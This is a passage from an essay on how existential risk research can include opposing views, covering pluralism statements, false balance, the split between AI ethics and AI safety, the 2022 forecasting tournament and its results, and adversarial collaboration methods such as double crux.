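Some of Cremer and Kemp's remedies require little agreement about values. Researchers would keep the study of risks separate from ethics and state their moral assumptions openly. They would also borrow from disaster research, which examines the hazard itself, how exposed and vulnerable people are, and how governments respond. Cremer and Kemp give the example of spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight. If a nuclear war or a solar flare stopped the spraying for long, the warming it had masked would arrive very fast, even though the spraying itself may not look like a catastrophic risk.

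Cremer and Kemp's more radical proposals concern power. They want the field to include scholars from more disciplines, backgrounds and moral outlooks, and they want assemblies of ordinary citizens to approve policy recommendations. One reason is fairness, because everyone bears the risk. Another is accuracy, for which they rely on Hong and Page's work, although Thompson had already found weaknesses in it. They also see democracy as a fail-safe, since voters are unlikely to accept a scheme that might kill them. Voters would stop some reckless plans, but they could also stop a useful one that frightens people. The fairness argument is the strongest of the three, and it applies much more to decisions than to forecasts.

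### What the pluralists signed

In May 2023, the Future of Humanity Institute and CSER held a four-day workshop on pluralism in the field. Eighteen researchers who attended signed the *Statement on Pluralism in Existential Risk Studies*, whose principal author was Gideon Futerman of Oxford. They committed to including more methods, moral outlooks and visions of the future. They want more work from neglected disciplines such as anthropology and peace studies, and more people from outside the United States and northern Europe. They also want more people to share in funding decisions, which a few now control.

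The signatories argue that the evidence is too sparse to make a decisive case for any single approach, so the field should pursue several. Disagreement may produce ideas that nobody would have had alone, and people with different reasons for concern can still support the same policy. Nobody knows for certain which ethical theory is right. The signatories accept that pluralism will bring more conflict and slower agreement, and that the most influential people will lose some power. Beard, Cooke and colleagues (2023) also worried about conflict. For *Exploring Futures for the Science of Global Risk*, they had members of the field create stories about its possible futures, and concluded that the field needs ways to resolve disputes.

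The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), a think tank, focuses on ethics in its own statement. GCRI has often worked from utilitarian premises, but it also backs the work of a colleague, Andrea Owe, an ecocentrist. She thinks the ultimate goal is flourishing ecosystems and wants humanity to spread them across the universe. Owe and her colleagues sometimes take no position in their joint papers on whose ethical view is right, because they all want to prevent a global catastrophe. But GCRI rejects ethical views that favour more catastrophic risk, though it thinks people can learn something by considering them.

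Owe shares the cosmic ambitions that Cremer and Kemp criticise. The main disagreement between Owe and others who have those ambitions is about what is valuable. A panel of one utilitarian and one ecocentrist could therefore overlook the same things about technology, despite holding different moral theories.

### Objections to pluralism, and the replies

Effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good and fund much of the research on existential threats, argued about the 2023 statement on their online forum. A commenter called quinn complained that it praised pluralism without saying anything anyone could disagree with, and asked for a list of what the field should include and what it should keep excluding. Futerman admitted that the statement was vague but said it had to be, to win such varied signatories. He then made some specific suggestions that would have improved the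 statement. Researchers could map the chains of cause and effect behind several threats to find the best places to intervene, or study how to reduce the power of the organisations that create the most risk.

Another commenter on the *Statement on Pluralism in Existential Risk Studies* went further, arguing that if differences are a strength, the field should want more homophobes and more people who would like China to invade Taiwan, which the signatories plainly don't want. The commenter suspected that they wanted variety only where it would move the field to the left. Larks, who thought the field was already overwhelmingly left-wing, asked how it could attract conservatives. Futerman suggested a theory of existential risk based on the ideas of the conservative thinker Edmund Burke, and said that the community would have to negotiate its boundaries over time. But organisers still need a criterion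 at the start, because the negotiators will be the people whom the original boundaries let in.

Including more views may also lower standards. Oscar Delaney argued that funders who select on more criteria will do worse on each, so choosing researchers partly by background will mean some loss of originality, clarity or mathematical skill. Futerman replied that the existing criteria are bad at finding original work. He suggested that funders could set a minimum standard and hold a lottery among the proposals that meet it. This would maintain some quality and limit the influence of funders' tastes, but it wouldn't help anyone whose work the funders wrongly judged to be below the minimum. Delaney was keener on unusual ideas than on demographic criteria, since a failed research project usually does little harm and a successful one may be very valuable.

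Some methods have also earned more weight than others. Astronomers can estimate how often large asteroids hit the Earth far better than anyone can foresee what advanced AI will do. The signatories could answer that they are asking the field to try more methods. Hedging is a good reason to fund new methods, but it doesn't justify trusting their results as much as those of a method with a long record.

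John Halstead, who has written about climate risk, asked what a believer in radical democracy should do if most people rejected climate science. Carbon dioxide would still warm the planet, whatever the majority believed. Cremer and Kemp had already conceded that how representative a view is doesn't show whether it is right. They claim only that relying on one rare outlook is risky when nobody is sure.

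A later statement by CSER researchers and their collaborators (CSER, 2024) offers a better answer. It proposes that scientists identify and measure threats, using peer review, and that everyone have a say in how society responds. Both Kemp and Ord signed it, so the proposal has support on both sides of the original quarrel.

The CSER statement then blurs the distinction by crediting people who suffered from past mistakes with "special expertise". It gives the example of eminent academics who predicted famines that would kill hundreds of millions, and says the resulting campaigns did great harm to people whom the campaigners thought unfit to make their own choices about having children. Those people knew best what the campaigns were doing to them, but agronomists were better placed to find the error in the forecast.

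### False balance

Organisers who try to be fair may create false balance by giving two positions equal standing when the evidence for them is very unequal. Climate reporting is the classic case. In *Balance as Bias* (2004), Maxwell and Jules Boykoff examined 636 articles on global warming that four leading American newspapers published between 1988 and 2002. About 53% gave roughly equal attention to the view that humans were contributing to the warming and the view that natural fluctuations alone could explain it. By 2001, the UN's climate panel had concluded that greenhouse gases had probably caused most of the warming of the previous fifty years. The reporters were following the ordinary professional rule of hearing both sides.

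Readers can be misled even when they know how many experts hold each view. In a 2016 study, the psychologist Derek Koehler told people how many economists on a panel agreed with various claims. Participants who also read a comment from each side saw less difference between the claims that nearly all the economists accepted and the claims that split the panel. Publishing a head count beside a two-sided debate therefore only partly prevents readers from being misled.

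Well-informed people remain far apart on the chance that AI will cause extinction, so organisers can fairly let both sides argue about it. But giving equal standing to someone who denied that AI systems have ever treated anyone unfairly would be false balance. Organisers have to judge each question separately. They can give two people equal time to speak without reporting that their claims are equally well supported.

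### Four tests for admission

The table compares four tests an organiser could use to choose a panel on whether to spray reflective particles into the upper atmosphere.

| Test | Whom it lets in | Whom it shuts out |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise | Atmospheric scientists, and others who understand part of what might happen | Outsiders who might question an assumption that the experts share |
| Being affected | Farmers who depend on the monsoon, whatever they know about the atmosphere | People not yet born, unless someone speaks for them |
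| Having a distinct argument | A historian who thinks a war would interrupt the spraying | The tenth scientist with a familiar argument, however eminent |
| Saying what would change one's mind | Anyone who can name a finding that would move them | Dogmatists, but also people whose objection is moral |

Futerman doubts that anyone is an expert on existential risk, because no existential catastrophe has happened. But spraying would depend on rainfall, aircraft and treaties, and an organiser can look for experts on each of these even if nobody understands the whole problem.

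Cranks often have the most distinctive arguments, so a test of distinctness also needs a minimum standard of evidence and something like Longino's requirement that critics respond to criticism.

People asked what would change their mind can easily cheat with a technically valid answer such as "only an actual extinction", so the organiser should ask for a finding that could turn up within a few years. Even then, an honest person may struggle to name one, as participants in the 2023 study of AI risk found. New data also won't sway someone whose objection is one of principle, such as the view that no country may alter another's climate without its consent.

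For questions of fact, the organiser should choose participants mostly for their expertise and distinct arguments. She should ask everyone what would change their mind, but not exclude those who struggle to answer. For deciding what risk is acceptable, it matters more whether a person is affected. If too many people are affected to fit in the room, she can choose some of them by lot.

Inviting people with different views doesn't ensure that all of them are heard. One commenter on the pluralism statement warned that confident dissenters tend to crowd out quieter ones, who may disagree with them as much as with the majority.

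### Present harms and extinction: the dispute over AI

Researchers who study the harm AI does now, such as biased decisions about loans or jobs, usually call their field AI ethics. Those who worry about extinction mostly belong to AI safety, which also studies more ordinary failures. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) describes the main complaint on each side. The distraction argument, from the ethics side, is that concern about unlikely future disasters takes money, talent and attention from people whom AI is already hurting. The scoping argument, from the safety side, is that ethicists' calls for justice are often too vague for engineers to act on.

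Researchers in the two fields mostly work separately. Roytburg and Miller analysed 6,442 papers from twelve conferences and found that 83.1% of co-authorship links stayed within one field. Some separation is normal, because most researchers write with close colleagues. But just 5% of papers supplied over 85% of the connections between the fields, which is more worrying because those connections would be easy to lose.

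In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) used a language model to classify about 3,500 AI ethics and AI safety papers by how they treated the other field. They labeled 95.4% of the papers "disengagement". Only 59 papers tried to join the two fields' concerns, and 32 attacked the other side. Ethics papers were more than four times as likely as safety papers to attack. The 95.4% figure makes the fields look more hostile than they probably are, because a paper about a biased hiring tool has no particular reason to discuss extinction. The labels are also uncertain, because the researchers' own scores agreed only modestly with the model's until they read its reasons and revised some of their scores.

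The distraction argument makes claims that people can check. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) critiques it premise by premise. One premise is that talk of extinction has increased investment in AI, but the release of ChatGPT could explain both the investment and the talk. The paper grants that technology executives may distract from present harms when they resist regulation and offer to regulate themselves. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) cites an experiment by Hoes and Gilardi, in which stories about extinction made people more concerned about catastrophe without making them less concerned about present harms. This is good evidence against distraction in individuals, but it is little evidence about funders and legislators, who have to divide limited money and time. Even if the distraction argument is correct, it is not a reason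 to think extinction is less likely.

If a panel estimating the chance that AI will cause extinction admits only people who work on that risk, it will get many who chose the work because they were already worried. Selecting for distinct arguments would also admit the ethics researchers who say that fears of losing control assume AI works better than it does. Some of them published that argument in 2022, and AI systems have become far more capable since then, so its defenders would need to bring evidence of recent failures. Asking members what would change their minds suits this panel well, and some researchers have volunteered for a version of it. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) mentions public wagers between opponents, which force each side to name a result that everyone can observe. A researcher whose only objection is that people harmed by AI today shouldn't have to wait has no forecast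 to offer, so they would contribute little to this panel.

People whom an algorithm has wrongly refused a benefit have a great deal to contribute to a panel that advises a government on AI policy, because they know how the harm happens and would suffer if the government turned its attention elsewhere. Extinction would affect everyone, so being affected by it gives no group a special claim to a seat. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) warns that if "AI safety" comes to mean only preventing future catastrophes, political deliberation about it will exclude people who know how to reduce present harms. Companies could then talk about safety while resisting effective rules. Nobody has tested that prediction, but organisers can easily avoid the danger by listing the harms a panel will consider before they invite anyone.

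Some researchers may belong on both panels. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that AI's present effects on society and politics could make other existential threats worse. For example, AI-written propaganda might make people distrust official warnings in a pandemic. The paper proposes mechanisms like this but doesn't estimate how much they matter. If the effect is large, researchers who study propaganda have evidence directly relevant to the chance of extinction.

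The camps also share at least one demand. Cremer and Kemp complained in 2021 that the field hardly considered stopping dangerous technologies. In 2023, according to Roytburg and Miller, a call for a moratorium on AI research won broad support in both camps, though the camps still disagreed about which harms mattered most.

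## Do forecasting tournaments bring opposed views together?

One way to get a varied panel to argue well is to pay its members for doing so. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which offered money for accurate forecasts and for explanations that persuaded other people. Experts and superforecasters finished almost as far apart as they had started on the questions that had divided them most, though the organisers had expected the two groups to end up close together.

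The idea came from Ezra Karger and Philip Tetlock, a psychologist whose earlier research had identified the superforecasters. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that in 2021 people who wanted numbers for existential risks often cited one man's estimates, from Toby Ord's book *The Precipice*. Karger and Tetlock could find no systematic survey of what a large group of people thought about all the main threats, so they set out to conduct one.

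### How the tournament worked

The tournament had 169 participants, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. The institute has also published these two numbers reversed, but Bridget Williams, who wrote up the results on biological risk, reports that 89 superforecasters completed the opening survey, so there can't have been only 80.

The organisers recruited the superforecasters through Good Judgment, a forecasting company, and found experts by advertising and by approaching university departments, laboratories and organisations that work on existential risk. Eight of the 14 experts on biological risk were still graduate students, and Williams warns that the 14 don't represent their field. About 42% of all the experts had been to a meeting of effective altruists, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, so the experts were probably more worried about existential risk than a random sample of their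 professions would have been.

Participants first forecast alone, without seeing anyone else's forecasts. They then joined teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, and revised their forecasts after discussion. In the third stage, the organisers merged these teams so that each contained both groups. Finally, every team looked at other teams' forecasts and made its last changes.

At each stage, participants had to give reasons for their forecasts. Each team also wrote a shared page with the strongest argument for its median forecast, the arguments for a higher or lower one, and its members' remaining disagreements. In total, participants wrote more than five million words.

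Every participant forecast the chances of catastrophe and extinction by 2030, 2050 and 2100. Each also got a random selection of 45 shorter-run questions, such as how much the most expensive AI training run would cost by 2024. The organisers spent about six months on definitions because people had used "AI risk" to mean anything from annoyance to extinction.

The organisers kept one subject, deadly pathogens, out of the discussion because they feared that debating how a virus could kill a tenth of humanity might produce information that would help someone try it. Participants gave forecasts about pathogens only in surveys before and after the tournament, without written reasons.

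### Paying for forecasts that nobody can check

A forecaster who correctly predicted extinction could not be paid afterwards, so the tournament used reciprocal scoring for its long-run questions. This method pays forecasters for predicting what other forecasters will say.

Before the tournament began, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) proposed in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that forecasters be scored on how well they predict other people's judgements. They call this a silver standard, and scoring against what actually happens a gold standard. In the simplest version of this reciprocal scoring, an organiser randomly divides forecasters with good records into two teams, and each person tries to predict the other team's median. They also recommend "shadowing", which pairs every question that won't resolve for years with a reciprocal question that the organiser can score within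 days.

Suppose two teams are asked how likely an engineered virus is to kill more than 1% of humanity by 2100. The five members of one team answer 1%, 2%, 4%, 6% and 12%, so their median is 4%. On the other team, Ann answers 5% and Carl answers 15%. If the penalty is the square of the distance from that median in percentage points, Ann loses 1 point and Carl loses 121.

Ann couldn't see the other team's answers. But if she expected its members to study the evidence and answer as accurately as they could, her best strategy was to do the same. *Mantic Monday 11/15*, an Astral Codex Ten blog post on the method, describes the accurate answer as a Schelling point, an answer people settle on without communicating because each expects the others to choose it.

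There may be Schelling points other than the truth, though. If everyone has read that Ord put the risk from AI at 10%, they could all answer 10% without thinking. Both medians would then be 10%, and everyone would get a perfect score. No one could do better by changing their own answer, so this is an equilibrium, just as it is when everyone aims for the truth. Karger and his co-authors accept that collusion and lazy guessing are possible equilibria. They want ground rules that make both impractical or unattractive, leaving honest effort as the only equilibrium.

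Carl's problem is harder to fix. Suppose he answered 15% because he knows about a laboratory technique unknown to the other team. Even if he is right, he loses 121 points, and he would have lost none by ignoring what he knows and answering 4%. Reciprocal scoring can elicit what careful people would conclude from shared evidence, but it can't reward someone for being the only person who is right. Carl can avoid the penalty for answering 15% only by convincing the others before they answer, which is a good reason to offer a prize for persuasion as well. The tournament also asked people for their own forecasts separately from their predictions of other people's, so a dissenter could at least record their own estimate.

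Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, tested the method on questions with checkable answers, randomly assigning forecasters to different incentives. Those who tried to predict other forecasters were as accurate as those paid under a proper scoring rule, which gives people their best expected score when they report their honest probability. Both groups did better than a control group. This is encouraging for short-run questions, but it can't show that the method works for questions about the year 2100.

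In the tournament, the people who best predicted others' forecasts also gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every source. This may not mean that better forecasters were less worried, because superforecasters outscored experts only by being better at predicting other superforecasters. The two groups did about equally well at predicting the experts. Superforecasters are a fairly small community whose members have spent years discussing forecasts together, so some of them may have scored well because they already knew their friends' views.

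### What the two groups predicted

The table gives median forecasts for 2100. The tournament defined catastrophe as a tenth of humanity dying within five years, and extinction as fewer than 5,000 people surviving. For a single threat, the experts are those who study it.

| Outcome by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
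| Catastrophe from AI | 12% | 2.13% |
| Extinction from AI | 3% | 0.38% |
| Extinction from nuclear war | 0.5% | 0.07% |
| Extinction from pathogens | 1.01% | 0.012% |
| Extinction from natural causes, such as an asteroid | 0.004% | 0.004% |

The last row surprised Karger, who had thought that experts might be gloomier about everything. The two groups agreed almost exactly about asteroids and other natural dangers, where the geological record gives some idea of how often disasters happen. They were also fairly close on natural epidemics. Several teams worked out from history that a disease would have a 20–24% chance of killing more than 1% of humanity by 2100. Both groups allowed for better medicine, and Astral Codex Ten reports that the experts settled on 8% and the superforecasters on 4%.

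In the table, the split appears widest on pathogens, where the experts' estimate is more than eighty times the other group's, but only seven biological experts answered the final survey. The two groups gave similar forecasts for particular routes to disaster, such as laboratory leaks and the use of biological weapons. Williams suggests that one or both groups may have failed to connect their overall estimates to these routes. The experts may instead have had another route in mind, such as an AI system releasing a pathogen.

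The groups disagreed more about how AI would change the world than about how quickly it would develop. The experts expected an advanced AI system by 2046, and the superforecasters by 2060. The experts expected AI to have written three *New York Times* bestsellers by 2038, and the superforecasters by 2050. But the experts gave a 25% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2100, while the superforecasters gave 2% or 3%. Even when the superforecasters had to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that could replace every kind of human labour, would exist by 2070, their median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 1%.

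People who feared AI more also tended to fear nuclear war and pandemics more, according to *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. This would be surprising if each person had judged each threat purely on its own evidence. It suggests that part of the disagreement comes from people's general sense of how fragile the world is.

The exact percentages deserve little trust. The institute also surveyed members of the public, whose median estimate of the chance of extinction was 5% when the question used percentages. When it used odds and gave examples of very unlikely events, the median was about 1 in 15 million. An employee of the institute said the size of the difference had surprised the team, but he thought the tournament's participants were probably less susceptible because the experts already had settled views and superforecasters are used to probabilities. He is probably right, but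 even a much smaller effect could meaningfully change an estimate as low as 0.38%.

### Why so few people changed their minds

Avital Morris, who wrote about the institute's plans after the tournament, says the organisers had thought argument would lead participants to converge on similar probabilities. Few did, even among the most active. Morris adds that the two camps gave similar forecasts on many of the shorter-run questions. If people who fear AI and people who don't expect the same results in 2030, those results can't show who is right about 2100. The organisers can't say whether participants converged on the shorter-run questions, because participants had too many to answer and recorded too few early forecasts.

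*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *International Journal of Forecasting*) offers a psychological explanation. Perfectly rational people weighing weak evidence about the future should have learned something from each other in four months. But people with ordinary human limits tend to look for evidence that confirms what they already think, especially when events won't prove them wrong for decades. As support, the paper reports that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future. The same participants also overestimated how worried other people were.

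The first of these findings has a reasonable explanation, since someone who thinks AI will become dangerous only once it surpasses human beings should forecast little unusual in 2024 but serious danger by 2100. Overestimating other people's worry is harder to justify, although it could come from spending a lot of time with people who share it. Both findings concern the worried participants, but the sceptics didn't change their views much either, and their near-term forecasts of AI turned out to be too low.

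Critics have a simpler explanation, that many participants hardly knew the arguments. Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten, who put the chance of extinction from AI at 33%, thought that many had never really encountered the case for taking that risk seriously, perhaps including some "AI experts" who might have worked on robot arms. He doubted that even a clever person could absorb it in a couple of months of discussion while also answering a dozen other questions.

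He relied partly on an account by Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was worried about AI and took part in the tournament. McCluskey noticed nobody with much machine learning expertise among the participants he met. He complained that the organisers had spread the persuasion over 59 questions and asked each person to concentrate on at least 15. He would have preferred to argue about a few cruxes, such as how suddenly AI would pass from human to superhuman ability. Many superforecasters suspected that recent AI progress was hype, and he couldn't get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed. His main success was with someone who thought it a great mystery how a machine could understand cause and effect. McCluskey referred him to the work of Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who had developed a mathematics of causation, and the man began to think that the problem might be solvable.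 But the man probably had other doubts that they never discussed.

Other participants described similar frustrations in the comments on the institute's announcement. One recalled spending about 90 minutes on a single pandemic forecast. Feedback often took more than a week to arrive, and by then he had forgotten most of his reasoning. His dozen teammates were mostly anonymous usernames. Another wanted to set up calls because he couldn't remember ever having a really productive argument in a comment thread. People also have less reason to argue with opponents they don't expect to stay, and a third commenter pointed out that 51% of the experts had dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

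Karger replies to such complaints that the 22 people in the 2023 study came to understand each other's arguments and still barely converged. So ignorance of the arguments can't be the whole explanation, though it may have mattered in 2022, when many participants apparently knew less. The institute also went back to a few participants in May 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and most of them kept their old forecasts. The sample is too small to prove much, but these participants had just seen AI improve faster than many forecasters had expected. If unfamiliarity with AI had been the main obstacle, more of them would probably have changed their forecasts.

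### How the first forecasts turned out

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. The total presumably includes each date as a separate question. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025) gives the detailed results.

Both groups underestimated AI progress. Three of the questions were about standard tests of language models: MATH (competition problems), MMLU (a broad set of exam questions) and QuALITY (understanding of long texts). The experts had given the results that AI systems achieved probabilities of 21.4%, 25% and 43.5% respectively, and the superforecasters had given 9.3%, 7.2% and 20.1%. In July 2025, AI systems also performed at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad, which the experts had given an 8.6% chance and the superforecasters 2.3%. Across the four questions, the experts' probabilities averaged 24.6%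 and the superforecasters' averaged 9.7%.

The experts did much better than the superforecasters on the AI questions, but the two groups were about equally accurate overall, partly because the experts did worse on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed only 0.01 million tonnes that year, against median forecasts of 0.32 million from the superforecasters and 0.60 million from the experts. The experts had expected faster change than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, but this brought their forecasts closer to the outcome only in AI. The AI results alone therefore don't show that experts are better forecasters in general.

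The most accurate group in the tournament was 0.18 standard deviations ahead of the least accurate, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Both groups did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, roughly level with the bottom 3% of participants.

The median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than the typical individual's. If scores follow a bell curve, an improvement of that size would lift a middling forecaster above about 84% of the others. The result parallels Page's theorem about averages, although the institute used medians.

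However, individual participants failed to outperform either of two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The combined forecasts may have been slightly better than the no-change rule, but there was no sign that they beat the trend rule. The rules had an advantage because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that move slowly. Extinction is also an unlikely event that hasn't happened, so a rule that always predicts no change will have a perfect record on it unless extinction occurs.

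The organisers had hoped to use these early results to decide whose long-run forecasts to trust. But when they compared each person's accuracy on the resolved questions with that person's forecasts of the main risks by 2100, they found correlations close to zero. Worried and relaxed people were about equally good at forecasting the near future, so their track records don't favour either side.

The next batch of questions will resolve in 2030. On one, the experts gave a 9% chance that Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists, and the superforecasters gave 1%. On another, both groups predicted about two international health emergencies with at least 10,000 deaths by then, so only the first question can do much to show which group forecasts better.

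### A panel without a debate

The institute also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which launched in November 2025 and surveys computer scientists, economists and other specialists every month, along with superforecasters and members of the public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), its founding report, describes the aim as mapping what these groups believe about AI and why. The panel isn't meant to change their minds, so if the groups converge, the most likely causes are events and what members read elsewhere.

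Early results suggest that forecasters are still underestimating AI. The fourth round of questions covered the use of AI in AI research, which some experts believe could sharply accelerate progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026) said that recent test results suggested the median expert was substantially underestimating progress. The 2022 participants had also underestimated it, but the experts in this round had already seen ChatGPT.

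In the fifth round, in February 2026, superforecasters predicted when AI would beat them at forecasting, and a dispute followed over what they had said. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* objected that "bullish" misdescribed their views and that the institute's blog post had left out nuances in its full report. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in human forecasters, but its complaint could still be right. Most people read only the summary, so a framework can record opinions carefully and still misinform the public about them.

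For the eighth round, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed the panel in April and May 2026 about AGI, which it defined as AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. According to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert thought there was an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. Assuming it arrives by then, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

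In 2022 the experts expected advanced AI 14 years earlier than the superforecasters did, whereas the superforecasters now expect it three years earlier than the experts. Events since then may have narrowed a gap that remained after four months of paid argument, but the definition of advanced AI and the panel of experts have also changed. The tournament recruited many of its experts through organisations concerned with existential risk, while the new panel draws on a much broader group, which probably contains fewer people who expect AI to transform the world soon. Some of the convergence may therefore come from asking different people.

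The eighth round was also the first to repeat a question from the panel's opening survey in 2025, about AI's effect on human society by 2040. If the institute keeps asking the same people the same questions, it can distinguish changes of mind from changes in membership. Agreement on when AGI will arrive would not settle the larger dispute over whether AI will kill everyone. In 2022, the two groups' forecasts of when advanced AI would arrive were only 14 years apart, but their probabilities that AI would kill everyone differed by a factor of eight.

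## What does adversarial collaboration achieve?

In an adversarial collaboration, opponents agree on what evidence would count for each side, then look for it together. This differs from the 2022 tournament, where the organisers chose the questions and the participants argued about them. Adversarial collaboration comes from psychology, where opponents can usually run an experiment. People who argue about extinction can't, so they have had to look for substitutes.

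### Kahneman's rules

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman disliked the way academics usually argue in print, where one publishes a critique, the other replies, the first answers the reply, and neither concedes anything. In 2001 he, Ralph Hertwig and Barbara Mellers published rules for an alternative, adversarial collaboration. They advised anyone tempted to write a critique to first consider offering to do joint research. If the differences run deep, they wrote, the two sides should ask a colleague they both trust to act as arbiter.

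The opponents then design a study together. Before they see any data, each side says which results would change its mind, at least somewhat, and how it would interpret results it doesn't expect. The arbiter records these statements so that nobody can misremember them. Both sides accept in advance that the first study will probably be inconclusive, and each may propose another experiment after seeing the results. The arbiter controls the data and can publish with one side if the other refuses to cooperate. Otherwise everyone signs a joint paper, and if they still disagree, each side adds its own discussion of a fixed length.

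Kahneman later used the method on one of his own findings. In 2010 he and the economist Angus Deaton had reported that people's everyday happiness stops rising with income above about $75,000 a year. Matthew Killingsworth then found that it keeps rising. With Mellers's help, Kahneman and Killingsworth reanalysed the data together, and in 2023 they reported that happiness does level off, but only among roughly the unhappiest fifth of people, so each had been partly right. They could find this out because they had a large dataset that both accepted as relevant, which people debating extinction risk don't have.

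### What the adversaries say

*Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* (Isch, Tetlock and Clark, 2025) surveyed or interviewed 29 scholars from 13 adversarial collaborations. Ten of them (34%) said they or their opponents had changed their beliefs, seven (24%) said nobody had, and twelve (41%) said it was complicated. Some of those twelve thought both theories had improved, or that they now knew when each one held. One scholar objected that science is about theory and evidence, so scientists' prior beliefs don't matter.

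None of the 29 scholars said that the results had favoured their opponent, and five complained that their opponent hadn't changed enough. If the projects were fair tests, one would expect at least a few scholars to admit that the results had gone against them. Perhaps the experiments rarely produced a clear winner, as one arbiter suggested when she said both sides had been exaggerating beforehand. But some scholars may have interpreted mixed results in their own favour.

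The participants were still enthusiastic. Most found the work harder than an ordinary project because they had to argue about every choice of method, but none thought the result was worse than their other research. When asked about personal conflict, they most often said there had been none. Twenty-seven said they would do it again, though nine of them only under particular conditions.

These answers probably make the method look better than it is. All the respondents came from projects that had produced a publication or were close to it. Isch and colleagues also wrote to scholars whose project had broken down, but none answered, and other failed projects may never have been recorded. A commenter on the forum post *There should be a public adversarial collaboration on AI x-risk* recalled that many teams had dropped out of a 2019 contest for adversarial collaborations. Tetlock and Clark have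 promoted the method for years. They are open about the bias in their sample, and they didn't measure anyone's beliefs before and after the collaborations.

The survey's advice is more useful than its percentages. Respondents recommended choosing opponents who are curious and respectful, writing down the project's terms almost like a contract, and including junior researchers, who have less invested in either theory. Arbiters sometimes paused a heated meeting or negotiated with each side separately. One arbiter analysed the data without knowing which experimental condition was which, so she couldn't favour anyone. Isch and colleagues suggest that when a theory's leading defenders won't take part, an organiser could recruit people who work with them. That might bring in some weaker theories, whose leading defenders have the most reason to stay away.

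Language models may reduce the work in the early stages of adversarial collaboration. *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience* (Mellers, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) used them to extract the competing claims in a dispute about why people overestimate the share of minority faces in a display, and to propose experiments. The researchers improved the proposed designs and ran two experiments, after which the two camps' confidence in the main hypotheses converged. This one success shows that opponents can converge when they have an experiment to run, but without a comparison group it doesn't show that the language models helped.

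### Double crux

The Center for Applied Rationality, an American organisation that runs workshops on reasoning, teaches a quicker exercise called double crux. Two people who disagree begin by restating their disagreement in concrete terms. Each then looks for cruxes, beliefs that, if false, would change their mind about the main question. A double crux is a belief that the two disagree about and that is a crux for both. Once they find one, they argue about it instead of the main question, or look up the answer.

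Suppose Ann opposes a new high-security laboratory and Ben supports it. Ann would drop her objection if she learned that such laboratories almost never leak, and Ben would drop his support if he learned that they leak every few years. The leak rate is a double crux, and they can study the records of existing laboratories to estimate it. But if Ben wants the laboratory because it might produce a vaccine that saves millions, and would accept a few leaks for that, the leak rate is only Ann's crux, and evidence about it might change her mind but not his.

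The exercise's reputation seems to come mostly from people who have enjoyed using it. It also does not account for how likely each answer to a crux is. Someone may truthfully say that she would change her mind if an AI killed a thousand people next year, but naming that event does little to advance the discussion if she thinks it almost impossible. Rosenberg and colleagues call such events "red flags" and reserve the word "crux" for questions whose answers would change beliefs a lot on average, weighted by how likely each answer is.

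### Disputes that no experiment can settle

According to the forum post that called for a public collaboration on AI risk, the two sides might fail to find evidence that could settle anything if they relied too much on thought experiments. *Theoretical adversarial collaboration* (McQueen and Müller, 2026) offers a procedure for disputes of this kind. McQueen, a philosopher, and Müller, a physicist, found no philosophy journal article that applied a rigorous adversarial procedure to a purely theoretical dispute.

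Their template has an advocate, who defends a theory, and a critic. The two first identify the theory's weak points and agree on what kind of argument would answer the critic's concerns or show that the theory needs revision. The critic must then state the strongest version of the theory in their own words and practise defending it to other people, while the advocate checks that they have it right. The critic develops objections only after this step, and the advocate checks those for misunderstandings too. The advocate then answers them using only ideas that the theory's defenders have already published. The two repeat the objections and answers until either the critic admits that a new and non-obvious argument has met an objection or the advocate admits that the theory needs new ideas. If the advocate can answer everything with familiar arguments, the collaboration hasn't succeeded yet.

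McQueen and Müller developed the template by working on each other's theories. In one project, McQueen defended a proposal that consciousness causes quantum systems to settle into definite states, and Müller asked whether anyone could realistically test it. With a mediator, they built the simplest test case they could and found that the theory needed far more mathematics than they had expected. They then swapped roles for a theory of Müller's about observers and the external world.

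People are easier to recruit under these rules because nobody has to abandon a theory. But success is measured by novelty, and a false theory can lead to plenty of novel arguments. Two people who both want a publication also have a motive to decide that they have found something new enough to publish. The advocate could also dismiss a good objection as a misunderstanding. McQueen and Müller treat the mediator as optional, but one seems close to essential when the participants don't already trust each other.

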